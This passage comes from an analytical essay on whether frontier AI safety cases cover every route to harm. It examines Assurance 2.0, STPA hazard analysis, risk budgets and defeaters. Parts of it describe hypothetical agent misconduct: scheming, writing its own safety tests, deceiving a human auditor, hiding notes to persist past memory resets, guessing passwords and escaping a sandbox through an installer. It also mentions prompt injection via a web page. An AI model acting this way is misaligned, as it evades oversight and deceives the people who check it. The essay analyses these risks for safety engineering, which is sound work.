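The problem grows with the number of parts. Seven tiers of threat actor, three harm vectors and two kinds of target give 42 risk models. If each has a 0.8% chance of producing a serious attack in a year, and they are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 29%. To keep the total within 1% whether or not the risks are independent, a developer has to set limits for the risk models that add up to 1%. An equal split would give each a limit of 0.2% if there were five risk models, and about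 0.024% if there were 42.

Goemans and colleagues assume that this problem does not arise in the footnote to their introductory example, and they do not return to it at step A2, where the number of parts is likely to be largest. They also state the objective without numbers, so a developer has no total to divide among the parts. Barrett and colleagues mention another form of claim, that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage. That would supply a total, if developers could measure against it reliably.

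The risks covered by C2.1 (no uplift) and C2.2 (no risk) can add up to more than zero even if both claims are true, because "no uplift" does not mean no added danger. In the invented example, non-experts could go from 5 solved tasks to 13 with the system's help and still be below the apprentices' 14. C3.1 could then be true even though the non-experts had become much better at finding flaws. A system could give this much help in every risk model, to every tier of attacker, without making any of the sub-claims false.

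### Branches that combine

Adding up the risks from separate branches misses interactions, in which success in one branch raises the risk in another. Suppose a data analyst wants to disrupt a water company. With the system's help, he writes a phishing message that gets him one employee's password, which opens the employee's mailbox. The system also helps him find a flaw in the company's control software, but only someone already inside the network can reach that software. A tester who assesses phishing and flaw-finding separately would find a stolen mailbox and a flaw that no outsider can use. But if the password also opens the company's remote-access service, the analyst can enter the network and reach the flaw.

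Greenwell and colleagues found this fault in the case for a single European air traffic system. One of its arguments divided the airspace into geographic areas and inferred the safety of the whole from the safety of each area. It did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next area. Controllers could follow the rules within every area while the whole system still broke them at the borders. Both readers independently marked this as "fallacious composition", inferring a property of a system from its components without considering how the components interact.

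In defeater D5.2, Goemans and colleagues recognise that skills within one risk model can interact. They attach no such defeater to the higher-level claims C3.1 to C3.n, even though an attacker could also combine whole routes to harm.

Testing every combination is not practical, because the 42 risk models above form 861 pairs and a real attack may have more than two stages. For each risk model, a developer could instead identify what an attacker would have gained by the end, such as a password or access to the network, and check which of the other risk models would then be easier to carry out.

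### When the easiest attacks stand in for the rest

The template's shortcut of testing only the "easiest" risk models is valid if any system that could help with a harder attack could also help with an easier one. This is often plausible because a complex attack usually contains simpler steps.

But "easiest" combines the difficulty of the attack with the skill of the attacker, and the system's help may not increase steadily with either. Suppose the system proposes 100 possible flaws in a program and 2 of them are real. An expert can check all 100 in a week and find the 2, while a non-expert can't tell which are real and wastes the week. The system gives the non-expert no uplift but still saves the expert a good deal of work. A version of this problem already appears in the template's reason for automated evaluations, which is that a skilled attacker could build an agent around the system.

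The template's elicitation rule weakens the inference further, because it requires more effort for higher tiers of attacker. A developer who tests only the easiest risk models may therefore see the system at its weakest, then draw a conclusion about attackers who would have improved it considerably. If the system fails under limited elicitation, that is little evidence of what it would do after a government had fine-tuned it.

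The developer could check the assumption by testing a few harder risk models with full elicitation, or by searching earlier results for systems that failed easy tasks but passed hard ones. A handful of such cases would rule out using the easy tasks as a screen for the rest.

### Boundaries drawn too tightly

C1.1 concerns the risk from deploying the system. An agent that attacks an outside company during a test before release, or a thief who copies the model from the developer's servers, can cause the same damage without deployment. Goemans and colleagues say that they focus on deployment decisions and that assurances about earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, also matter. Reading C1.1 as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk" therefore drops a restriction they included deliberately.

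A developer can also draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. The template's "realistic setting" is fairly generous but covers only "practical and typical" enhancements. Running a thousand copies of the system that share what they learn may be practical for attackers but not yet typical, so a developer could follow the definition and still leave this set-up out.

Time is the hardest of these boundaries to draw. The Swiss waste store has to remain safe for ten million years, and its safety case assumes that any future human intruders will have present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues saw almost no way to avoid that assumption, but pointed out that unforeseen inventions might make the analysis worthless. An AI developer has to cover a much shorter period, but technology changes much faster during it. People will keep building better tools for a system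 after the developer has tested it, and the test result describes only what the system could do with the tools available at the time.

The division between conventional and novel attacks also changes over time, because a conventional attack is one that uses "currently observed" techniques. Suppose criminals invent a new method a month after release. At first it falls under C2.2, where the developer is watching for new attacks. Once the method is common and well understood, it becomes conventional and falls under C2.1, but the developer chose the risk models for C2.1 before the method existed and has not tested for it. The revision protocol should lead to a new test if someone at the company notices that the attack has changed category.

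## The view that completeness should be stated as a claim and each step made deductive

A gap in a safety case is easiest to miss when the false premise was never written down. Assurance 2.0, a method of writing safety cases, tries to prevent this by requiring writers to state every premise a step needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". When a step goes through a list, such as a list of hazards, they ask for evidence that the list is complete and that, if every item on it has the property in question, the whole does too. The first is the completeness claim, and the second is a general form of joint acceptability.

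The main argument for this view is that every inductive step contains an unidentified doubt. Suppose a developer shows that a system cannot help with malware, phishing or finding software flaws, and concludes that its cyber risk is "very probably" acceptable. A reviewer can't tell whether "very probably" allows for a fourth route to harm, for attacks that combine the three, or for weak tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call this an "anonymous doubt" and want the developer to remove or identify it. They argue that if the sub-claims only suggest the conclusion, then the reasoning is faulty or a sub-claim is missing, and either could hide a danger.

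### Five permitted steps

The method allows only the five building blocks that Bloomfield and Netkachova found in real cases, so an author always knows what each step must establish. For a decomposition by hazard, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a side-claim that the author has identified all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. A developer who followed this rule would have to assess phishing and flaw-finding together as well as separately.

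The side-claim has the same role as K in the aircraft example. Bloomfield and Rushby write it as a condition on the step, with W for the side-claim, S for all the sub-claims together and T for the claim above:

W → (S → T), which is equivalent to (W and S) → T.

Logically, a side-claim is one more premise, but it is drawn separately because it is meant to justify the step. The author can support it with evidence, give it an argument of its own, or leave it as an explicit assumption.

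An argument made of such steps has the form of a proof, written in ordinary language. This style is called Natural Language Deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the label as a criticism, because much everyday argument is not deductive, but Bloomfield and Rushby adopted it "with pride". Unlike in a mathematical proof, the premises are only reasonable or plausible, so the conclusion is too.

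Software can check whether such an argument is valid, meaning that its parts fit together and every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption, but people have to judge whether the premises are true. Clarissa, a software tool for the method, treats each step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it, so a false completeness claim passes the automatic check.

Evidence needs two steps, one from the evidence to a claim about what was measured, and another from that claim to one that is useful to the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American military aircraft in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures did not show that the fuselage needed armour most, because they measured damage only on planes that had survived, and the air force wanted to know about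 survival. The low figure for engines suggested that planes hit there had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes. In the cyber template, the measured claim is that the system scored below the apprentices, and the useful claim is that it lacks the ability. The side-claim about elicitation, C7.x, connects them.

A case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. To reach this point, they search for defeaters and may ask another team to write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. They can also put a number on their confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* gives a newer method for doing so.

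### Seven days to take a system offline

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the cyber template's branch for novel attacks, using the invented deadlines of one day, five days and one day. The claim they wanted to establish, T, is that it takes at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. It has three sub-claims:

- S1: Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
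- S2: The developer revises the safety case within five days.
- S3: The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

The deadlines add up to seven days, but T does not follow from S1, S2 and S3. Suppose the monitoring team reports an attack on Friday evening and the safety team opens the report on Monday morning. Both teams can meet their own deadlines while the system stays online for more than nine days. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim, W, that the three activities run in sequence and without delay between them. The inference then needs only two elementary rules:

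1. S1, S2, S3 and W are each true.
2. So "S1 and S2 and S3 and W" is true. (This is conjunction introduction, which joins separate truths into one statement.)
3. If "S1 and S2 and S3 and W" is true, then T is true.
4. So T is true. (This is modus ponens, which goes from "if P then Q" and P to Q.)

Without W, the third line would be false. The evidence for S3 is a successful test of the emergency protocol, with a side-claim that the test represents real conditions. Barrett and colleagues themselves raise a defeater for S3, which is evidence that the company would not follow the protocol under pressure.

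Another defeater they say someone could add is that this part of the case considers only monetary harm. It limits the damage from a novel attack to $1 billion. An attack on a hospital network that cost $50 million and killed several patients would fall within that limit, even though Goemans and colleagues count injury as part of cyber risk. The seven-day step is still valid. The gap is higher in the argument, where limits on time and money replace the claim of "no risk of novel cyberattacks". To make that step deductive, the developer would have to state that only financial loss matters, which few reviewers would accept.

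The example also uses "seven days" for two different periods, which its logical form does not reveal. The seven days in the claim include the day allowed for detection, so they seem to begin when the attack does. The $1 billion limit comes from past losses in the seven days after detection, which leaves out any earlier damage. Barrett and colleagues warn that simple rules of inference do not protect an argument from equivocation, the use of one expression in two senses.

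### Doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect authors to settle every doubt. An engineer may design a system to survive any two faults and have good evidence that this is enough, but three faults could still occur. The engineer then estimates how likely that is and how bad it would be, decides whether to accept the risk, and records the decision. A doubt knowingly accepted in this way is a residual doubt. Barrett and colleagues summarise Bloomfield and Rushby's three categories of doubt and tentatively add a fourth, contextual doubt.

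| Category | What is in doubt | Possible example in a cyber case |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness doubt | Whether the sub-claims really guarantee the claim above | The list of risk models may lack an important route to harm. |
| Evidential doubt | The evidence, especially small flaws that affect many items | The same test software may have lowered every score slightly. |
| Interior doubt | Whether a logically valid step is sound in the actual context of use | A step that relies on taking the system offline may not suit a system that people can download. |
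| Contextual doubt | Outside conditions that the developer does not control | Attackers may get better tools after release. |

Doubt about completeness belongs in the first row, and it is hard to accept responsibly. Bloomfield and Rushby require an assessment of the risk posed by each residual doubt, but concede that this may not always be possible. Barrett and colleagues found no procedure for such an assessment in Assurance 2.0.

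Barrett and colleagues then tried to assess the doubt that monitoring might miss a novel attack for more than a day. An expert would have to estimate how often such attacks would go unnoticed and how much harm they would do. But the template relies on monitoring for novel attacks because nobody can assess them in advance. They expect this problem to arise for other AI risks too, and suggest that arguments might have to rely more on resilience.

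### A separate argument about confidence

The older practice in Goal Structuring Notation is to accept inductive steps and assess how much confidence they deserve. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues observed that inductive arguments typically dominate safety cases. They proposed writing a safety argument, which covers how the developer has dealt with each hazard, and a linked confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. They complained that mixing the two often produced a rambling document with material added "just in case".

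Every inference, item of evidence and piece of background information in the safety argument is an assertion that may need support. A marker links each assertion to the part of the confidence argument where the author gives grounds for it, identifies any "assurance deficits" (gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence) and explains why the remaining ones are tolerable. The author can reduce a deficit by changing the system's design, restricting the system's use, adding independent evidence to the safety argument, or collecting more evidence for the confidence argument. Since this work could go on forever, Hawkins and colleagues would weigh the cost of reducing a deficit against the risk it presents.

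Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump with five listed hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. The safety argument addresses each hazard in turn. The confidence argument has to show that the list is complete and correct, because an omitted hazard might invalidate the whole case. Hawkins and colleagues therefore take completeness as seriously as Bloomfield and Rushby do.

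The two methods differ in what happens when support for completeness is weak. In Assurance 2.0, if a reviewer's doubt about the list holds up, the claim that depends on the list counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The authors must then repair the case or explicitly accept the doubt. In the older method, the doubt lowers confidence, and someone has to judge whether the remaining confidence is enough. Hawkins and colleagues also concede that a large case may have too many assertions for each to get its own confidence argument. They would prioritize the assertions that matter most for reducing risk, so an author could omit the confidence argument for a list whose completeness looks uncontroversial.

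A defender of the older practice can answer that Assurance 2.0 only moves the inductive step. Bloomfield and Rushby would support the side-claim "all hazards have been identified" with evidence that analysts diligently used an accepted method. But diligent analysts sometimes miss a hazard, so the step from their diligence to a complete list is inductive. The decomposition is now deductive, but the uncertainty remains in the evidence for the side-claim. The change still helps reviewers in practice, because they can find the uncertain step and read exactly what it assumes.

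There is little evidence on whether the stricter form leads to fewer omissions. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers in the underlying ideas, and they planned to evaluate the method in industry. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. According to Barrett and colleagues, at most two of them named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins expects more from a better process than from new notations and tools. He wants to correct confirmation bias, safety cases written after the fact, and safety cases treated as paperwork, all of which could still occur when the argument is deductive.

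### The branch for everything else

A developer can make any list of risks complete by adding a branch for "all other risks". Every risk is either on the original list or not on it, so logic alone guarantees that the new list covers everything. This creates the catch-all problem, because the developer now has to show that all the unlisted risks are acceptable, and nobody can design a test for that. Without the extra branch, the developer can test every item, but logic no longer guarantees that the list is complete.

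The developer can assert that no unlisted route to harm carries an unacceptable risk either in a sub-claim or in the side-claim. Both versions of the list require the same proof, because a side-claim is logically just another premise.

In the cyber template, the branch for novel attacks is a catch-all if "novel" means "not conventional". The risk models for conventional attacks, however, are a list that a developer can test but cannot prove complete by logic.

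Bloomfield and Rushby ran into the problem in their own example, a calculation of a system's reliability that used experts' probability estimates. They identified two doubts, about whether the estimates were valid and whether they were repeatable. They were not sure these were the only ones, so they added a third claim, "other doubts", and described it as nugatory, meaning it had no real content. For early drafts they recommend a similar "something missing here" side-claim, which has no evidence and serves as a reminder that the step is unfinished.

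Even a logically complete division depends on its definitions. Hawkins and colleagues divide the pump's insulin doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not, and note that one might call this a tautology. But some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and an attacker could send one. Unless the definitions settle whether the resulting dose counts as "commanded", both branches may leave it out in practice.

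Automation has a similar limit. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes software that checks the content of Assurance 2.0 cases. In a case for a small drone, one rule required every listed assessment to be complete, and the software reported that the case did not show this for the security assessment. It could detect this because the security assessment was already on the list. If the list had omitted it, the rule would have found nothing wrong.

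In Murugesan and colleagues' introductory example, a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim can safely drive the boy to a football game. The argument covers Tim's legal qualifications, his accident record, his reputation and anything in his life that might affect his driving. They point out that it leaves out the condition of Tim's car. All four sub-claims could be true even if his brakes were about to fail. Stating that "these four topics are all that matter" would not have added the car to the list, but it might have prompted the father to ask what else could go wrong.

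The best reply to the catch-all problem is that people can challenge an assumption once it is written down. Because Goemans and colleagues stated that conventional and novel attacks cover every cyberattack that matters, a reader can test that statement against the password-guessing agent. If they had left it out, the reader would first have to work out that the argument depended on it. The burden of proof is also on the developer, so a reviewer can reject an unsupported completeness claim without naming the missing risk.

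But writing an assumption down doesn't force anyone to examine it. Assurance 2.0 and the cyber template both allow assumptions without support, so a hurried developer could add "we have identified all the hazards" to every list without checking it.

The standard of indefeasibility is supposed to prevent this, but it is hard to apply to frontier AI. Under the 2020 paper's definition, a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts its authors do not know about. Taken literally, that would rule out every safety case for a frontier system. Under the 2024 version, authors need only be confident that no decisive doubt remains, which is a matter of judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote that version mainly for conventional systems such as aircraft flight controls, and they hold that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of a system's workings and hazards, which developers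 do not have for a frontier model. For now, the completeness claim in such a case is likely to remain an assumption or a residual doubt unless the developer has a credible method of searching for hazards. In Assurance 2.0, that method comes from outside the argument.

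## The view that the sub-claims should come from a systematic hazard analysis

Safety engineers at the University of York recommend that developers look for hazards before writing any argument. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual order of work in safety engineering. Engineers define the system and its setting, identify the events that could cause harm, and assess how likely and how severe each harm would be. They eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the rest, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what remains. The safety case then explains and justifies this work, and its branches are the hazards the engineers found.

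Many AI safety cases start with the argument instead of a hazard analysis. For example, an author decides to make an inability argument and then works out which sub-claims it needs. This can produce a claim whose support fits it poorly. Feakins and colleagues criticize one such claim, C2.2 in the cyber template, for having evidence but no argument. An explicit argument would have had to show how a plan for responding to novel attacks supports the claim that there is no risk of them.

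Feakins and colleagues also want evidence from the system's whole life. In one of their examples, the hazard is a model that can help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The training data contains relevant information, which the developer can't fully remove because there is too much data. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records who accepted the remaining risk.

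This approach still needs a list of hazards, and Feakins and colleagues concede that it is unclear which ones a frontier developer should identify. Their worked safety case covers two hazards, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (a system that only pretends to share its developer's goals). They took both from existing work on AI safety cases, so the example does not show how an analyst would find these hazards or any others.

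Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, look for hazards in the setting where people use the system. (Habli is an author of both papers, and BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".) Their safety case has four connected parts:

- an ethics argument, which weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness
- a system safety argument, which covers the hazards of the wider system and controls such as monitoring and human oversight
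- an argument about any model that the developer trained for one specific purpose
- an argument about any general-purpose model in the system

They consider the work on dangerous capabilities essential, but object that it evaluates a model apart from any particular setting. One of their examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. It could recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Someone who listed only the model's capabilities would probably miss this hazard, because it depends on the patient.

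A systematic hazard analysis is difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer cannot examine every hospital, factory and office where customers might use it. Customers would have to do some of the analysis themselves.

### A scheming case rebuilt around pathways to harm

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out such a division of labour in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for internal use of its Gemini 2.5 model, applying it to an invented customer, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants an AI agent to write the robots' software.

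DeepMind's case was about scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developer does not intend. It rested on the claim that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues were surprised that the case did not first list the ways scheming could lead to harm. Without such a list, nobody could check that each of those ways required both abilities. For instance, an agent that acts faster than its overseers can respond may not need stealth.

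The case also suited Google better than its customer, RobotCorp. It relied on oversight within Google, which RobotCorp would not receive with the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues took the case's threshold for severe harm to be more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

They therefore wrote a new case around the routes to harm. Its top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. They divided this allowance between three branches:

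- 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice
- 1 in 40,000 for harm from the agent's mistakes
- 1 in 40,000 for harm from the agent's scheming

The limits add up to the total, so this division deals with aggregation, which the cyber template does not. The division requires a side-claim that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch. The team assigned each scenario with several causes to the branch of its dominant cause. They had not yet tested this rule on such scenarios, and they recorded that as a defeater.

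The scheming branch splits again, into harm through the robots' software and harm through the agent's direct actions on company systems. In the second part, the agent might corrupt the safety case itself, for example by writing the tests that the company then counts as evidence that the agent's code is safe. Someone starting from a list of capabilities could easily overlook this route.

The new case is an unfinished draft. The claim about the robots' software uses the whole allowance of 1 in 40,000 for scheming, which leaves nothing for the agent's direct actions. The team had no evidence yet that the new controls would work. During the trial, they also changed the question they were deciding from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on its controls.

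### Finding hazards by tracing who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Goemans and colleagues mention but do not apply, is a procedure for finding routes to harm. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces it to engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model. In her view, most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are all working as designed. Older methods such as Failure Modes and Effect Analysis concentrate on parts that break.

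Mylius (2025) explains the steps in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. For example, a developer might give a task to an AI agent that uses tools such as a command line and a program installer. The tools can reach other computers over a network.

1. **Losses.** The analysts list the outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. One loss here is that an outside firm loses data.
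2. **Hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. In this example, the agent's tools are running commands on a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint, that the tools must never do this.
3. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The developer commands the agent, the agent commands the tools, and the tools send requests over the network. Replies return to the agent through the tools, and the developer reads a log of what the agent did.
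4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider whether it could lead to a hazard if it is missing, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon.
5. **Loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, and why a safe command might fail to take effect.

The fourth step might produce this table for three of the commands.

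| Command | Missing | Wrong circumstances | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer opens network access | No hazard | The task needs one server, but the developer opens the whole internet. | The developer opens access before setting the list of permitted addresses. | Access stays open after the task ends. |
| Agent runs a command on another computer | The agent never logs out of an outside server. | The agent guesses a password to get in. | The agent runs the command before checking who owns the computer. | A scan keeps running after the agent has its answer. |
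| Developer stops the agent | The developer lets the agent carry on after a break-in. | The developer stops the agent halfway through repairing a server that it damaged. | The developer stops the agent an hour after the break-in. | The developer restarts the agent before finding the cause. |

In the fifth step, the analysts might ask why the developer took an hour to stop the agent. Perhaps the log arrives only once an hour, or perhaps the developer ignored a warning in it, believing that the tools could reach only a test server. In fact, a colleague had given the installer internet access so that it could fetch programs, and the agent used the installer to get out. Nothing has broken in the second scenario, since the installer does what the colleague wanted, but the developer is mistaken about how the system is set up.

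The cyber template's list of threat actors, harm vectors and targets would miss every entry in the table, because none of them requires an attacker. A developer who restarts the agent too early or stops it too late is not a threat actor, and neither error is a harm vector. The list would cover some of the causes that analysts might find in the fifth step, such as a criminal hiding instructions on a web page that the agent then follows, which involves an actor, a vector and a target.

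But the diagram leaves out, for example, a stranger who asks the same model for help with a phishing message, so no entry in the table covers that person. To include the stranger, the analysts would have to add members of the public as users and repeat the later steps.

### Published analyses of frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's code to outsiders. The scenario came from an earlier sketch of a control safety case, in which other AI models and a human auditor check the agent's work. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one of each through the remaining steps. The paper develops four scenarios in detail:

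- The security team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown, because the company wants to finish important research.
- A software bug leaves the agent with memories that a reset should have erased.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a malicious piece of work is trustworthy.
- The agent hides notes to itself in files that it has permission to edit, and so carries information past a memory reset.

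Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The demonstration cannot show how often this happens, because nobody analysed the same system without STPA. The first scenario closely resembles D2.2, the doubt about whether a developer would carry out a costly shutdown, which Goemans and colleagues recorded without STPA. The earlier sketch was also not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence that STPA does better than a thorough workshop. Mylius recommends a trial in which one or two people apply STPA inside an AI company and compare their findings with those from the company's current methods.

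The most concrete result Mylius reports comes from outside AI safety. With only two engineers working part-time for five months, a pilot study of service reliability at Google found defects. According to the study, finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", though that is a judgement in hindsight.

Other papers, including *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), have applied the method to loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes the hazard that safeguards do not match what a deployed model can do. One resulting constraint is that if a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. An inability case needs a similar constraint because its test results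 go out of date.

Mylius also turns the steps of the analysis into a safety case. The top-level claim divides into one claim for each loss, and each loss divides into the hazards that could cause it. The next levels are the commands that prevent each hazard, the ways each command could become unsafe, and the scenarios that could make it unsafe. The lowest level is evidence that the developer has dealt with each scenario. An author who follows this pattern does not have to invent the branches while writing the argument.

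### Risk models drawn from real attacks

A developer can also build a list of cyber risks from records of what attackers do. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They also used breach investigations by the security firm Mandiant and a public database of major cyber incidents.

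They used these sources to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI. They divided each attack into stages, from reconnaissance of the target to the final theft or disruption, and used incident data and expert estimates of cost to identify the hardest stages for attackers. They reasoned that AI would change the threat most where it made one of these hard stages much cheaper.

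They then selected 50 test challenges from an outside supplier. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (simplest) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

These scores are a poor guide to current models, but the way Rodriguez and colleagues chose what to test is still useful. Their list includes denial of service, the flooding attack missing from the cyber template's example harm vectors. They also count greater speed and scale as a risk in its own right, which the template does not. They found that cyber tests concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglect other stages, such as avoiding detection and keeping access after a break-in.

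Attack records are also biased, because they contain only what attackers have tried and someone has noticed. One of the sources covered the use of Google's Gemini by known hacking groups, so it would not include groups that nobody had identified. Choosing attacks by how common they are also favours established methods. An agent that guesses a password on its own initiative would not appear in a record of people misusing AI, although Rodriguez and colleagues name autonomous cyber agents as a separate source of risk.

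### Risk identification under the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes risk identification. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models on the EU market. Signing is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, whose rules for these models took effect in August 2025.

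Before a major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, a signatory to the Code must list the systemic risks the model could create. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories start from the types of risk in an appendix to the Code, which cover public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. These types of risk resemble the list of losses in STPA, so a provider still has to work out how its own model could cause each one.

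The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is and reduces any that are unacceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the provider must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. According to the law firm BCLP, before the model goes on the market the provider must also send the EU's AI Office a report describing how it identified the risks.

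The chapter (European Commission, 2025) adds that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. A provider may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Reviewers therefore have a reason to ask why a provider chose one method of finding risks over another. But the acceptability test leaves out any risk the provider never identified.

### Whether a method can vouch for its own list

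A hazard analysis cannot establish that its own list is complete. If the analysts leave the program installer out of their diagram, they will write no row for it, and the finished table will not show the omission. The people and tools that carry out the analysis can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes an STPA of a software tool that uses language models to perform STPA. The analysis found hazards in the tool, such as a rulebook that changes between runs and a tampered system description that steers the results. That second analysis may also need checking.

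Different methods also find different hazards. After Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues mapped RobotCorp's pathways and searched for defeaters, they compared their case with British government guidance on the risk from human insiders. They found that their case had not considered that the agent might influence employees, help a malicious employee gain new skills, or give an outsider access to company systems. The last omission was partly a choice of scope, because they had left misuse to a separate safety case. They acknowledged that in real engineering work this choice might have been a mistake.

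Mylius accepts that systematic methods other than STPA may reach similar results. The case for STPA is that reviewers can check the work. They can compare the diagram with the real system and see which commands the analysts considered and how each could go wrong. A bare list of risks from a workshop does not allow this. A systematic record also helps when the system changes. If the developer gives the agent a new tool, the analysts can add it to the diagram and see which rows to revise.

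STPA replaces one large completeness claim with several smaller ones, some of which are easier to support than others. The four ways a command can go wrong logically cover almost every possibility, and engineers can check the diagram against the system they built. But the lists of losses, hazards and causes remain open-ended.

The amount of work also grows quickly. Mylius counts at least 24 commands in the control structure, which gives 96 combinations to consider before anyone looks for causes. Mylius recommends concentrating on the losses and hazards that matter most. This makes the analysis manageable, but the analysts need a reason to believe that what they set aside is unimportant.

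A developer who adopts this view can support C3.x ("we have selected the right risk models") with a more modest claim, such as "we analysed this diagram by this method and compared the result with records of real attacks". The developer can establish the modest claim with documents, but the inference from it to C3.x is still inductive.

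## The view that completeness must be tested by independent challenge

No hazard analysis can prove that a list of risks is complete, but finding one credible route to harm that is missing from it proves that it is incomplete. On this view, the claim of completeness is therefore a hypothesis that people who did not write the safety case should try to refute. If a competent team looks hard for a missing route and finds none, the claim deserves more confidence.

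The people who write a list of sub-claims are badly placed to test whether it is complete. Whatever assumption led them to leave out a risk is likely to mislead them again when they check their work, and they usually want the safety case to succeed.

### Three ways to attack a claim

Safety engineers took the word "defeater" from philosophy, and they distinguish three types. The examples below are defeaters for the claim that an AI system cannot help a data analyst break into a power company. The evidence for that claim is that the system completed 9 of 40 test tasks.

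| Type | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | A data analyst has already used the system to break into a power company. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The marking program counted some solved tasks as failures. |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The testers gave the system no web browser, but an attacker would have one. |

An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true. Suppose someone points out that the developer never considered flooding attacks. The existing test results remain valid, and the system may turn out to be no help with flooding. The objection only undercuts the step from the listed risk models to C2.1, the claim about conventional attacks. But if flooding attacks matter, the same objection rebuts C3.x, the side-claim that the developer has selected the right risk models.

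In 2015 Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, described a method called eliminative argumentation, in which an author lists the reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters, and tries to eliminate each one with evidence. The evidence and the inferences can have defeaters too, so the author continues until only negligible doubts remain. Confidence in the claim comes from eliminating doubts, and accumulating favourable results adds little. A lamp's having lit a hundred times is some reason to expect it to light tomorrow, but checking the bulb, the wiring and the power supply gives a better reason, because each check rules out a way the lamp could fail.

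The method records progress as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. Finding a new doubt can change the record from 3 out of 3 to 3 out of 4, so a more careful search can make it look worse. A perfect record may also mean that nobody searched very hard. The list of doubts can be incomplete, just as the list of sub-claims can, so a lot depends on who searches for doubts.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

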